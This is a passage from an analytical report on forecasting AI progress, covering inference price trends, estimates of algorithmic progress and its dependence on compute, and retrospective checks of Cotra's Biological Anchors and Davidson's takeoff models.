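The last part is the seller's markup. Because the parts multiply, so do their yearly rates of decline.

Gundlach and colleagues separated the effects of markups, hardware costs and efficiency on prices. To account for markups, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open-weight models, shrinking markups may explain the difference. They then removed the fall in hardware costs, which they took to be 30% a year, and attributed the rest to efficiency.

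| Yearly fall due to | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller markups | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Greater efficiency | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The two efficiency figures agree closely, but the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The GPQA Diamond figure also depends on including only the models with the best combinations of cost and score. Across all open-weight models, costs on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, which is less than the fall in hardware costs alone.

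Chip performance per dollar has grown an average of 1.49-fold a year, but unevenly. According to Epoch AI, it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A three-year projection therefore depends on when new generations of chips arrive.

Counting operations can also understate what new hardware contributes. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a model also depends on memory and the connections between chips, which a per-operation price doesn't reflect. Some of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to efficiency may therefore come from better hardware.

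### Price falls that can't continue

Competition can shrink a markup only until the price reaches the seller's cost. If a seller charges four times what a task costs to provide, competition can cut the price fourfold. Spread over two years, that fall looks like a trend of prices halving every year. Extending the trend for another two years would put the price at a quarter of the seller's cost.

Competition seems to have lowered prices. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a LessWrong post, finds that open-weight prices fell significantly less than prices overall, and suggests that cheap open-weight models may have forced down the prices of later proprietary ones. Emberson and Roodman suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until rivals catch up, though they did not test this. If they are right, prices fell rapidly at first partly because developers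 lost that premium.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a price fell because the seller's costs fell or because it accepted a smaller markup. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% (Willison, 2026). OpenAI credited more efficient software, some of it written with the help of another of its models. It may also have accepted a smaller markup, and outsiders can't tell from the list price how much each contributed. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes a six-week period in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices. Investors can pay for such cuts for a while, but OpenAI already spends far more than it takes in.

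Some efficiency gains are also limited, such as those from quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the memory a model needs fourfold, and going from 4 to 1 could reduce it only fourfold again. The venture capital firm a16z, an early source of the claim that prices fall tenfold a year, said that further gains from quantization were uncertain and that the overall decline might slow.

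### Counting the same gain twice

Falling prices already reflect better algorithms, so a forecast that assumes prices will keep falling and adds algorithmic progress as a separate trend counts that progress twice. On the GPQA Diamond benchmark, costs fell 5.3-fold a year, of which algorithmic efficiency contributed 3.2-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 17-fold fall a year. Over three years, the forecaster would project a 5,000-fold fall instead of a 150-fold one, and the projected cost would be 33 times too low.

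*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids this mistake by estimating algorithmic efficiency from the 3.2-fold figure instead of Epoch AI's raw price falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, which also reflect changes in hardware and pricing.

Raw prices also mislead because, as the paper points out, developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, for example by training a small model for longer or on the outputs of a larger one. The paper cites an estimate that cutting computation per use tenfold requires 10 to 100 times more training compute. A projection that assumes both a price trend and growing training compute may therefore count the same compute twice, first as making models cheaper and then as making them more capable. Removing hardware costs from the price trend doesn't solve this, because Gundlach and colleagues count training a model on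 another's outputs as algorithmic progress.

The forecaster can avoid double counting by projecting the whole price from past prices, or by projecting hardware, efficiency and markups separately and multiplying the results. Projecting them separately takes more work, but it lets her keep markups from falling below zero.

### A budget for 2029

Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $1 per claim to check 10 million claims a year with a model. It wants to know what the same service will cost in 2029. It is satisfied with today's accuracy and will switch to the cheapest model that provides it.

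The finance department assumes that prices will fall fivefold a year, which would cut the bill from $10 million to $80,000 in three years. The number of claims is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 6.3 million to 16 million, so the range for the bill, conditional on that fall in prices, is $50,000 to $127,000.

The department could also allow for error in the measured trend. Using the relative error for GPQA Diamond widens the range to between $7,500 and $860,000. This range still assumes that GPQA Diamond is a good guide to the price of checking claims.

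For a full range, the department has to consider other trends. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Yearly fall in price | Basis | Probability | Bill in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Zhu's cheapest models | 30% | $1,250,000 |
| 5-fold | GPQA Diamond | 30% | $80,000 |
| 13-fold | Emberson and Roodman | 30% | $4,600 |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI's median | 10% | $80 |

Mixing the trends, with the same allowance for error around each, gives a middle estimate of about $50,000 and a 90% range from about $80 to about $5 million. The original conditional range has about a 10% chance of containing the bill, and the version that allows for statistical error has about a 50% chance.

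The department can ignore most of this range, because the difference between $80 and $50,000 hardly matters to a company that now spends $10 million. Its budget depends mainly on the slowest trend. The mixture gives an 18% chance that the bill will exceed $1 million, which was practically impossible under the original range. The true chance is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that each trend lasts for three years. If prices stopped falling, the bill would stay near $10 million.

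Even the full range holds only if the insurer continues to accept today's accuracy. Because that is the insurer's choice, the department should estimate the cost of the alternative separately. If the insurer switched to the best available model every year and the cost per claim tripled each year, the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues found, the bill in 2029 would be $270 million.

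## Algorithmic progress and its dependence on compute

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train AI systems and to run them. Projections of effective compute usually assume that the saving in training will keep growing at its past rate, however fast compute grows. That past rate is much less certain than the growth of compute, because nobody observes it directly. Algorithmic progress may also speed up or slow down with compute growth.

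### How researchers estimate it

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing models that perform equally well but were released at different times. If one model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another, released a year later, matches it after 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, algorithmic progress cut the compute needed by a factor of four that year. The saving can come from better training data as well as better algorithms. Pairs this easy to compare are rare, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish new models. Most researchers therefore fit an equation to many models at once.

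Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each one predicted text. A simplified version of their equation is

log *L* = constant − β × log *D* − γ × *t*

Here *L* is the prediction error, *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is the year. β measures how much additional text reduces the error, and γ measures how much a year of better methods reduces it. The ratio γ/β converts a year of better methods into the extra text that would have reduced the error as much. The full equation treats model size in the same way. Ho and his co-authors found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a nearly threefold reduction each year.

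In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They measured the effect of compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share the same methods and differ mainly in size. They attributed the rest of the improvement in the best models to better methods. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but results for individual families range from 1 to 50.

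Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate is higher still. Scher picked fixed levels of capability and tracked how quickly the compute needed to reach them fell. This measures catch-up progress, meaning how much compute a developer saves when matching what others have already done. Such a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. A developer at the frontier has no larger model to copy, so a catch-up rate is probably too high for projecting the best systems.

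With experiments, researchers don't have to guess how much compute anyone used. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Each run used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it compares | Progress per year | Range |
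|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute needed to predict text equally well | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute needed for equal capability, among the best models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Compute needed to match a level already reached | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200 (80%, around his overall guess of 20) |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Compute needed in small controlled experiments | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) |

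Over four years, progress of threefold a year compounds to 81-fold, and 16-fold a year compounds to about 66,000-fold. Ho's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He suggests that the Biological Anchors forecast may have predicted a date more than a decade too late because it underestimated this rate.

The estimated pace of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance threshold a researcher chooses. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the estimate could differ by about a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a difficult one. Old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a difficult threshold, so nearly all the credit for reaching it goes to better methods.

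### Selection bias

The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows what goes wrong if they don't.

If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models are better for both reasons, but the equation includes only the data, so fitting it attributes the whole improvement to data. The estimate of β is then too high, so γ/β is too low and algorithmic progress looks slower than it was. The bias reverses if developers with better methods use less data. That could happen if a company with a lead in algorithms can release the best product without an enormous dataset. Whitfill considers both possibilities plausible and doesn't claim to know which is right.

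To see how large the bias could be, he simulated performance using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The equation estimated 16.5% when methods and data had a correlation of 0.5 within each year, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Across all the correlations he tried, the estimates were off by up to about a factor of four. These figures depend on how much he assumed that methods differ between developers, which nobody has measured.

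Whitfill also compared estimates of β, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed and about 0.04 in the 2024 study. If the whole difference were due to selection, the study would have overstated the rate of progress ninefold on a logarithmic scale, and its estimate would fall from threefold a year to 13% a year. He calls this very much a first pass, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. Patel and Han chose the methods and data for their experiments themselves, so selection by developers couldn't distort their comparison in the same way. They still found progress of 57% a year, which makes such an extreme correction unlikely.

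The 2025 estimate is less affected by this problem because it measures the effect of compute among models that use the same methods. But this limits it to a very small sample of three families with four models each.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier that is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the multiplier differs greatly between small and large runs.

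They began with a small modern Transformer, the neural network behind most current language models. They replaced its newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes were worth less than a factor of two. Compared with an LSTM, the network that Transformers displaced, all the tested improvements together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they didn't test brings the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 study had extrapolated its trend to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023.

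The missing gains may appear only in large training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both types of network at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the two curves to the compute used in 2023 yields the missing gains.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
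| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Both come from ideas that developers had adopted by 2022. Much of the algorithmic progress could therefore come from a few old ideas whose benefits grew as developers used more compute, rather than from a steady stream of inventions.

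If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, measured progress depends directly on compute growth. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows about 63% a year if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, even without new inventions. This corresponds to an advantage proportional to compute to the power 0.35. If compute grew only twofold a year, the advantage would grow 27% a year, and if compute stopped growing, the advantage would stop growing too. Slower compute growth could also delay new discoveries, because an idea that works only at large scale looks unremarkable in a small test.

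Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Compared with an earlier Transformer instead of an LSTM, the same series of models shows a constant twofold advantage and no yearly progress. A forecaster can easily count part of the progress twice by estimating the effect of compute from modern Transformers and then adding algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs. The estimated effect of compute already includes the Transformers' advantage at large scale.

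The experiments used models of up to 29 million parameters, and the results are extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude of compute, which Ho calls heroic. His article for Epoch AI reports a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from the same research at 10²³ FLOP, whereas the revised paper gives 3,360-fold at about an eighth of that compute. The difference in compute explains only about a factor of two, so the total is sensitive to details of the fit. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the curves' slopes is 25% larger or smaller.

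Better training data is the other main explanation for fast progress, and it has different implications for a compute slowdown. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025, newer datasets reduced the compute needed for training 12-fold and newer model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. They suggest that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. If so, this part of algorithmic progress shrinks with scale. But they also argue that compute savings understate the value of new designs, many of which made very large training runs possible.

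*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that progress depends entirely on scale. Algorithmic progress has cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers may still have needed large experiments to find the improvements.

### The covariance calculation

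On a logarithmic scale, the growth of effective compute is a sum of two parts. If *c* is the growth of log compute over the forecast and *a* is the growth of the log gain from algorithms, then

Var(*c* + *a*) = Var(*c*) + Var(*a*) + 2 Cov(*c*, *a*)

Projections that treat the two as independent leave out the last term. Suppose algorithmic progress, *a*, is always above or below expectations by exactly as much as compute growth, *c*. If each has a standard deviation of *s*, their sum has a standard deviation of 2*s*. A forecaster who assumes independence calculates √2 × *s*, or 1.41*s*, so her range is 29% too narrow.

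In the 2030 forecast, the analyst expects compute to grow fourfold a year and algorithms to improve 3.5-fold a year, which gives 38,000-fold growth in effective compute over four years. Suppose both long-run rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, with no year-to-year fluctuations.

| Correlation between the two rates | 90% range for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
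| −0.5 | 4,000-fold to 370,000-fold |
| 0 | 1,500-fold to 960,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 750-fold to 2 million-fold |
| 1 | 410-fold to 3.6 million-fold |

The error from assuming independence is smaller when algorithmic progress depends less on compute. If algorithmic progress scales as compute to the power of 0.35, as in the LSTM comparison, and also has an independent uncertainty of 0.15, assuming independence makes the range about 13% too narrow.

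This correlation is between the future growth rates of compute and algorithms, and it changes the width of the range. Whitfill's note describes a different correlation, across developers in the same year, which biases the estimate of past progress and could have the opposite sign.

### Scarce compute and efficiency

A shortage of compute could also speed up algorithmic progress. Developers can often improve a model by making it bigger, but only if they have enough chips. In a shortage, they would have to improve models by making better use of each chip, and researchers who would have worked on scaling could work on efficiency instead.

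In a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a researcher who worked on one such analysis says there isn't much motivation to make algorithms work very well with little compute. Techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down. This would make past data exaggerate how much progress depends on compute, because developers chose methods partly to suit the large training runs they expected and might choose differently if they expected less compute.

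The argument that scarce compute makes developers more inventive is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Ho thinks that ordinary software progress explains much of this, especially if DeepSeek trained on the outputs of other models. If so, DeepSeek's result shows how fast a follower can catch up, not the effect of scarcity.

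More researchers can make up for scarce compute only if their work is a good substitute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues know of one attempt to estimate this, which they report was inconclusive. Experiments currently take most of the compute. The same paper cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company short of chips could keep running its experiments for a while by training smaller final models, which would weaken the link between training compute and algorithmic progress.

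On balance, the evidence suggests that compute growth and algorithmic progress are positively correlated in a slowdown that affects the whole industry and lasts for years. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and at least some important ideas help more at large scale. But a correlation of 1 is as hard to justify as a correlation of 0, because the best measurement of scale dependence comes from very small models, and gains from better data may not follow the same pattern.

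### Errors that cancel

The way researchers divide past gains creates another negative correlation. They know fairly well how much AI systems improved, so if they attribute too much of that improvement to compute, they must attribute too little to algorithms. The two errors partly cancel when a forecaster adds the contributions back together.

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. The capabilities of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), where a unit is a little less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The study's estimates for the three Llama families give very different splits of that growth between better methods and more compute. The last three columns of the table add each family's yearly gain from better methods to its implied gain from more compute.

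| Family | Estimated algorithmic progress | Gain from better methods alone | Total if compute grows fourfold | Total if compute grows twofold | Total if compute doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5-fold | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of five, but the totals for fourfold compute growth are almost identical. A simulation that draws the effect of compute and the algorithmic progress separately loses this agreement. Combining the effect of compute from Llama 2 with the algorithmic progress from Llama 3.1 gives growth of 0.88 units a year, and the reverse combination gives 0.33, neither of which fits past growth.

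The cancellation weakens as compute departs from its trend. With no compute growth, the highest total is about 50% above the lowest, because the projection then depends on how much of the past improvement came from algorithms. So the total is well known mainly when compute stays on trend, which is the case a conditional range already covers. The table also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate without more compute. If they don't, the totals in the last two columns are too high.

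### Projecting with an unknown correlation

While compute stays near its trend, a forecaster should project capability from its own past growth, without separating the contributions of compute and algorithms. She needs to separate them for futures in which compute growth changes. For those futures, she should sample the effect of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress together, in pairs that reproduce past capability growth. She also has to specify how algorithmic progress responds to the change in compute growth. Treating it as unaffected is also an assumption, so she should calculate the result for several possible responses.

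The analyst's simulation already assumed that algorithmic progress rises and falls in proportion to compute growth, because her multiplier of 0.86 from compute to the time horizon includes the algorithmic progress that came with compute in the past. If algorithms improved at a pace independent of compute, the multiplier would be only about 0.45, close to the slope that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured in models with fixed algorithms.

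The next table shows how three possible responses change the forecast. The middle column gives the central estimate if compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold. The last column gives the full range when compute growth is uncertain, as in the earlier simulation, and algorithmic progress has an extra standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year.

| Response of algorithmic progress to slower compute growth | Central time horizon at the end of 2030 with twofold compute growth | Full 90% range |
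|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion | Just under one month | Two and a half weeks to 13 and a half years |
| Doesn't change | Just under three months | Five weeks to seven years |
| Speeds up enough to replace half of the lost growth | Just over five months | Six weeks to six years |

If she can't choose between the rows, she can weight them. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, which reflect the lean towards a positive correlation, give a 90% range of a little under four weeks to nearly ten years. A reader who wants to know what a cap on compute would achieve needs the separate rows, because the estimate for twofold growth differs more than fivefold between the first row and the last.

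## The Biological Anchors forecast and its successors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of transformative AI from assumed paths for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. She defined transformative AI as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises her results in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* as a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

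Cotra's calculation has two halves. The first estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Because nobody knew, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One is the computation a human brain performs during childhood. Another is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. Three more estimate how much training a neural network with computing power similar to the brain's would need, with different assumptions about how much computation each piece of training data takes. The sixth bases the size of the model on the human genome. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one distribution, which gives non-negligible probability to anything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

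The second half estimates what the largest training run could afford each year:

affordable effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the requirement is no larger than this amount.

### Three assumed paths

Cotra gave the requirement a distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide but gave none to the three drivers. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute collected many of her assumptions in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and a summary posted with *Draft report on AI timelines* gives her figures for algorithms.

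| Driver | Assumed path | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | Price halves every 2.5 years for 50 years, then levels off | 1.32-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms | Compute needed halves every two to three years, up to a limit of one to five orders of magnitude | 1.26-fold to 1.41-fold |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, with an eventual limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP | 1.36-fold from 2025 to 2040 |

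To reach $1 billion by 2025, spending had to double about every six months, or grow fourfold a year. Multiplying the three rates gives growth in effective compute of about sevenfold a year until 2025 and 2.4-fold a year from then until 2040. Each anchor has only one path for algorithms, which differs between anchors because Cotra thought a low compute requirement would leave less room for improvement.

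She acknowledged that she had put little work into this half. Of the main parts of the model, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." She considered her hardware forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken" because she had neither read the semiconductor industry's forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six leading models published from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The required compute halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to two to three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She said that readers might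 reasonably shorten it instead.

Cotra also ran a sensitivity analysis with more conservative and more aggressive assumptions, and she published her spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own. This analysis shows how much the forecast changes when an input changes but doesn't measure how likely that change is, so the headline probabilities remained conditional on her central paths.

### Objections to the point estimates

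In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett argued that because the three drivers are point estimates, the final distribution leaves out uncertainty about them, so readers shouldn't treat it as the full uncertainty about the date. He doubted that the model would narrow the range most people already had in mind once that uncertainty was included. His own range before 2020 had been very roughly 10 to 100 years.

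Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came to a similar view. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for quantities such as the halving time of compute prices, instead of distributions that change over time. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

Barnett, by contrast, gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic, because hardware prices had recently been halving only every three to four years. A commenter supported him by calculating that a leading chip factory would cost the whole world's yearly output by about 2080 if its cost kept doubling roughly every four years and the world economy roughly every 25. Barnett concluded that the corrected distribution would be wider and later.

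Another commenter replied that widening a distribution thickens both tails, so Barnett's first correction should have raised the probability of transformative AI by 2030. Barnett's two corrections therefore shift the probability of early arrival in opposite directions.

The importance of the drivers became clearer in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict some of them in a tournament. With Cotra's own inputs, the model gave about a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. With the median inputs of the superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, it gave about 35% by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 much lower, at 3.75%.

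Hadshar and the institute also estimated a range for the result by running the model with the forecasters' most aggressive figures for all three drivers, then with their most conservative ones. They described the two results as equivalent to a 90% interval for the median estimate, which is right only if the three drivers are perfectly correlated. If the drivers were independent and equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, the interval would cover about 99.6%. A larger problem was that by 2023, Epoch AI's data showed some of the tournament's central estimates to be wrong, although the forecasters had made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date.

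### The check against later data

In February 2026, Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He used a 2025 report by John Crox, which compared a later model's assumptions with Epoch AI's estimates of what had happened since. The first and last rows of the table are the figures Alexander reports, and the middle row is calculated from them by division.

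| Growth per year | Assumed | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Training compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap. Most of the rest comes from the length of training runs, which Cotra had left out. Alexander found her assumptions about spending and hardware prices fairly accurate.

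Over ten years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 370,000, and growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by about 20 billion. The results differ by 4.7 orders of magnitude.

All four central estimates of algorithmic progress in the previous section are above 1.3-fold a year, so the direction of the error is fairly certain, but its size is uncertain. With the lowest estimate, 1.6-fold, the ten-year gap shrinks to about two orders of magnitude. Crox's comparison gives a wider gap than Alexander's, with growth of about 12-fold a year against 2.5-fold in the later model.

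Cotra's decision to slow the image-recognition trend explains less than a third of the error in her forecast of algorithmic progress. If she had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, she would have assumed progress of 1.7-fold a year, still far below 3.0-fold. Most of the error came from relying on that trend at all. By 2019 matching AlexNet had become an easy target, and measured progress tends to be slower for easy targets.

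She also found errors in her starting point. She had based the price of compute on a chip that was about to be replaced by a model with two to three times the performance per dollar. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she used, and they came to use about half of a chip's capacity, where she had assumed a third. Together, these corrections make compute six to 14 times cheaper than she had assumed. At her growth rate after 2025, a tenfold difference moves the forecast by less than three years.

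The comparison covers the inputs over roughly five years. It doesn't test the arrival date, because we can't use it to work out how much compute transformative AI needs. If the requirement is at the high end of Cotra's distribution, transformative AI could still arrive late despite the faster growth.

### What a distribution over growth rates would have changed

Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. He thinks putting distributions on the drivers could have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial input and given early dates more probability. A simplified version of the model shows how much difference these distributions might have made.

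From 2020 to 2031, growth of 3.6-fold a year adds 6.1 orders of magnitude to effective compute. Cotra's 10% for 2031 therefore means a 10% chance that the requirement was within 6.1 orders of magnitude of the largest training run of 2020. Her paths add about seven more by 2052, so the median requirement is about 13.1 orders of magnitude above that run. A bell curve through these two points has a standard deviation of about 5.5 orders of magnitude. If better algorithms contribute five orders of magnitude in total, the curve gives about 78% by 2100, close to her published figure.

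The next table keeps this requirement and changes only the growth of effective compute.

| Growth per year from 2020 to 2031 | Chance of transformative AI by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Exactly 3.6-fold | 10% |
| Centred on 3.6-fold, with one standard deviation either side running from 2.0-fold to 6.4-fold | 13% |
| 70% chance of 3.6-fold, 30% chance of 10.7-fold | 18% |
| 3.6-fold, corrected only for algorithmic progress of 3.0-fold | 29% |
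| Exactly 10.7-fold | 37% |

A symmetric distribution over growth rates barely changes the early tail. Over 11 years it adds 7.6 to the variance, compared with 30 from the requirement. Barnett and Hobbhahn were right that the range was conditional, but widening it evenly around the same centre would have raised the 2031 probability by only about three percentage points. The wrong centre caused a much larger error. Cotra would have needed to give substantial weight to growth far above her central path to get a noticeably higher early probability.

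This also supports Alexander's point about sensitivity. Changing algorithmic progress alone nearly triples the chance for 2031, but only if the analyst tries a value as high as 3.0. By comparison, if prices had halved every 3.5 years, as Barnett's view implies, the 2031 figure would have fallen only from 10% to 9%.

By 2052, however, the same uncertainty about the growth rate gives a standard deviation of eight orders of magnitude, more than the 5.5 for the requirement. The fixed paths therefore left out a small part of the uncertainty about 2031 but most of the uncertainty about mid-century. If growth continued at 10.7-fold a year, the simplified model would reach its median requirement around 2033 instead of 2052.

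### Did the rest of the model hold up?

Alexander concludes that Cotra got the hard parts right but that one badly estimated parameter ruined the result. He argues that compute drove progress and that better algorithms acted like a multiplier on compute, as she had assumed. He adds that dropping the strangest anchors and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the estimates, because the highest and lowest cancel out.

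A reply on LessWrong disputes this. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build AI. The reply argues that if a method produces such an estimate, its other estimates deserve suspicion too, even if two bad ones cancel. Even when extreme anchors on opposite sides leave the median unchanged, they widen the distribution, and the probability for 2031 depends on that width.

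The reply's second objection is that a forecast based only on training compute misses the gains reasoning models get from reasoning longer. AI progress accelerated after 2024, although GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, and earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times more than the one before. Alexander acknowledges the change but considers it too small to matter on a scale of 12 or more orders of magnitude. One commenter on the reply takes a similar view, arguing that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people.

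Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of forecasts based on biology, had rejected the whole method and argued for an earlier date. He expected researchers to find a new approach to AI well before the existing one reached Cotra's requirement. Alexander says no such approach has appeared, but Yudkowsky was right to expect progress sooner. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist had warned that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. The critic's main example was the assumption that hardware would keep improving, and the critique mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

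In 2023, Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, built a model on Cotra's framework. Crox's results on that model give another reason to doubt that a single input explains the miss.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's main change was to let AI systems speed up research on hardware and algorithms, which in turn speeds up AI progress. In his model, investment also jumps at a point he calls "wake-up", when companies and governments realise how much advanced AI could earn. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where users can run the model with their own parameter values.

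The model measures capability by the share of tasks AI could automate, weighted by their economic value. Davidson's central estimate is that going from 1% to 20% takes two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes four more. The feedback makes this second step fast, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he expected going from 20% to 100% of jobs to take about three years.

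This removes part of the problem with fixed paths, since the growth of hardware and algorithms now depends partly on what happens in the model. But the user still sets how fast investment grows before and after wake-up. With Davidson's own settings, full automation arrived around 2040.

Crox updated the model in two steps, and their separate effects are informative.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
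|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Alexander writes that the model gives a date of 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers. Faster growth alone moves the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from a lower compute requirement, which Crox cut 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. If that is right, the original requirement was also badly wrong. But the 2.5% is a rough estimate within a range of 1% to 10%, and Crox says it is hard to ground in data, so this correction is less well supported than the one for growth.

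His final forecast also allows for slower growth in compute as costs rise. Its central date is 2027–28, its aggressive date is 2026 and its conservative date is 2035. The 2026 date comes from making all the main assumptions favourable and the 2035 date from making them all unfavourable, so the two dates are not the limits of a probability range.

### The AI Futures model

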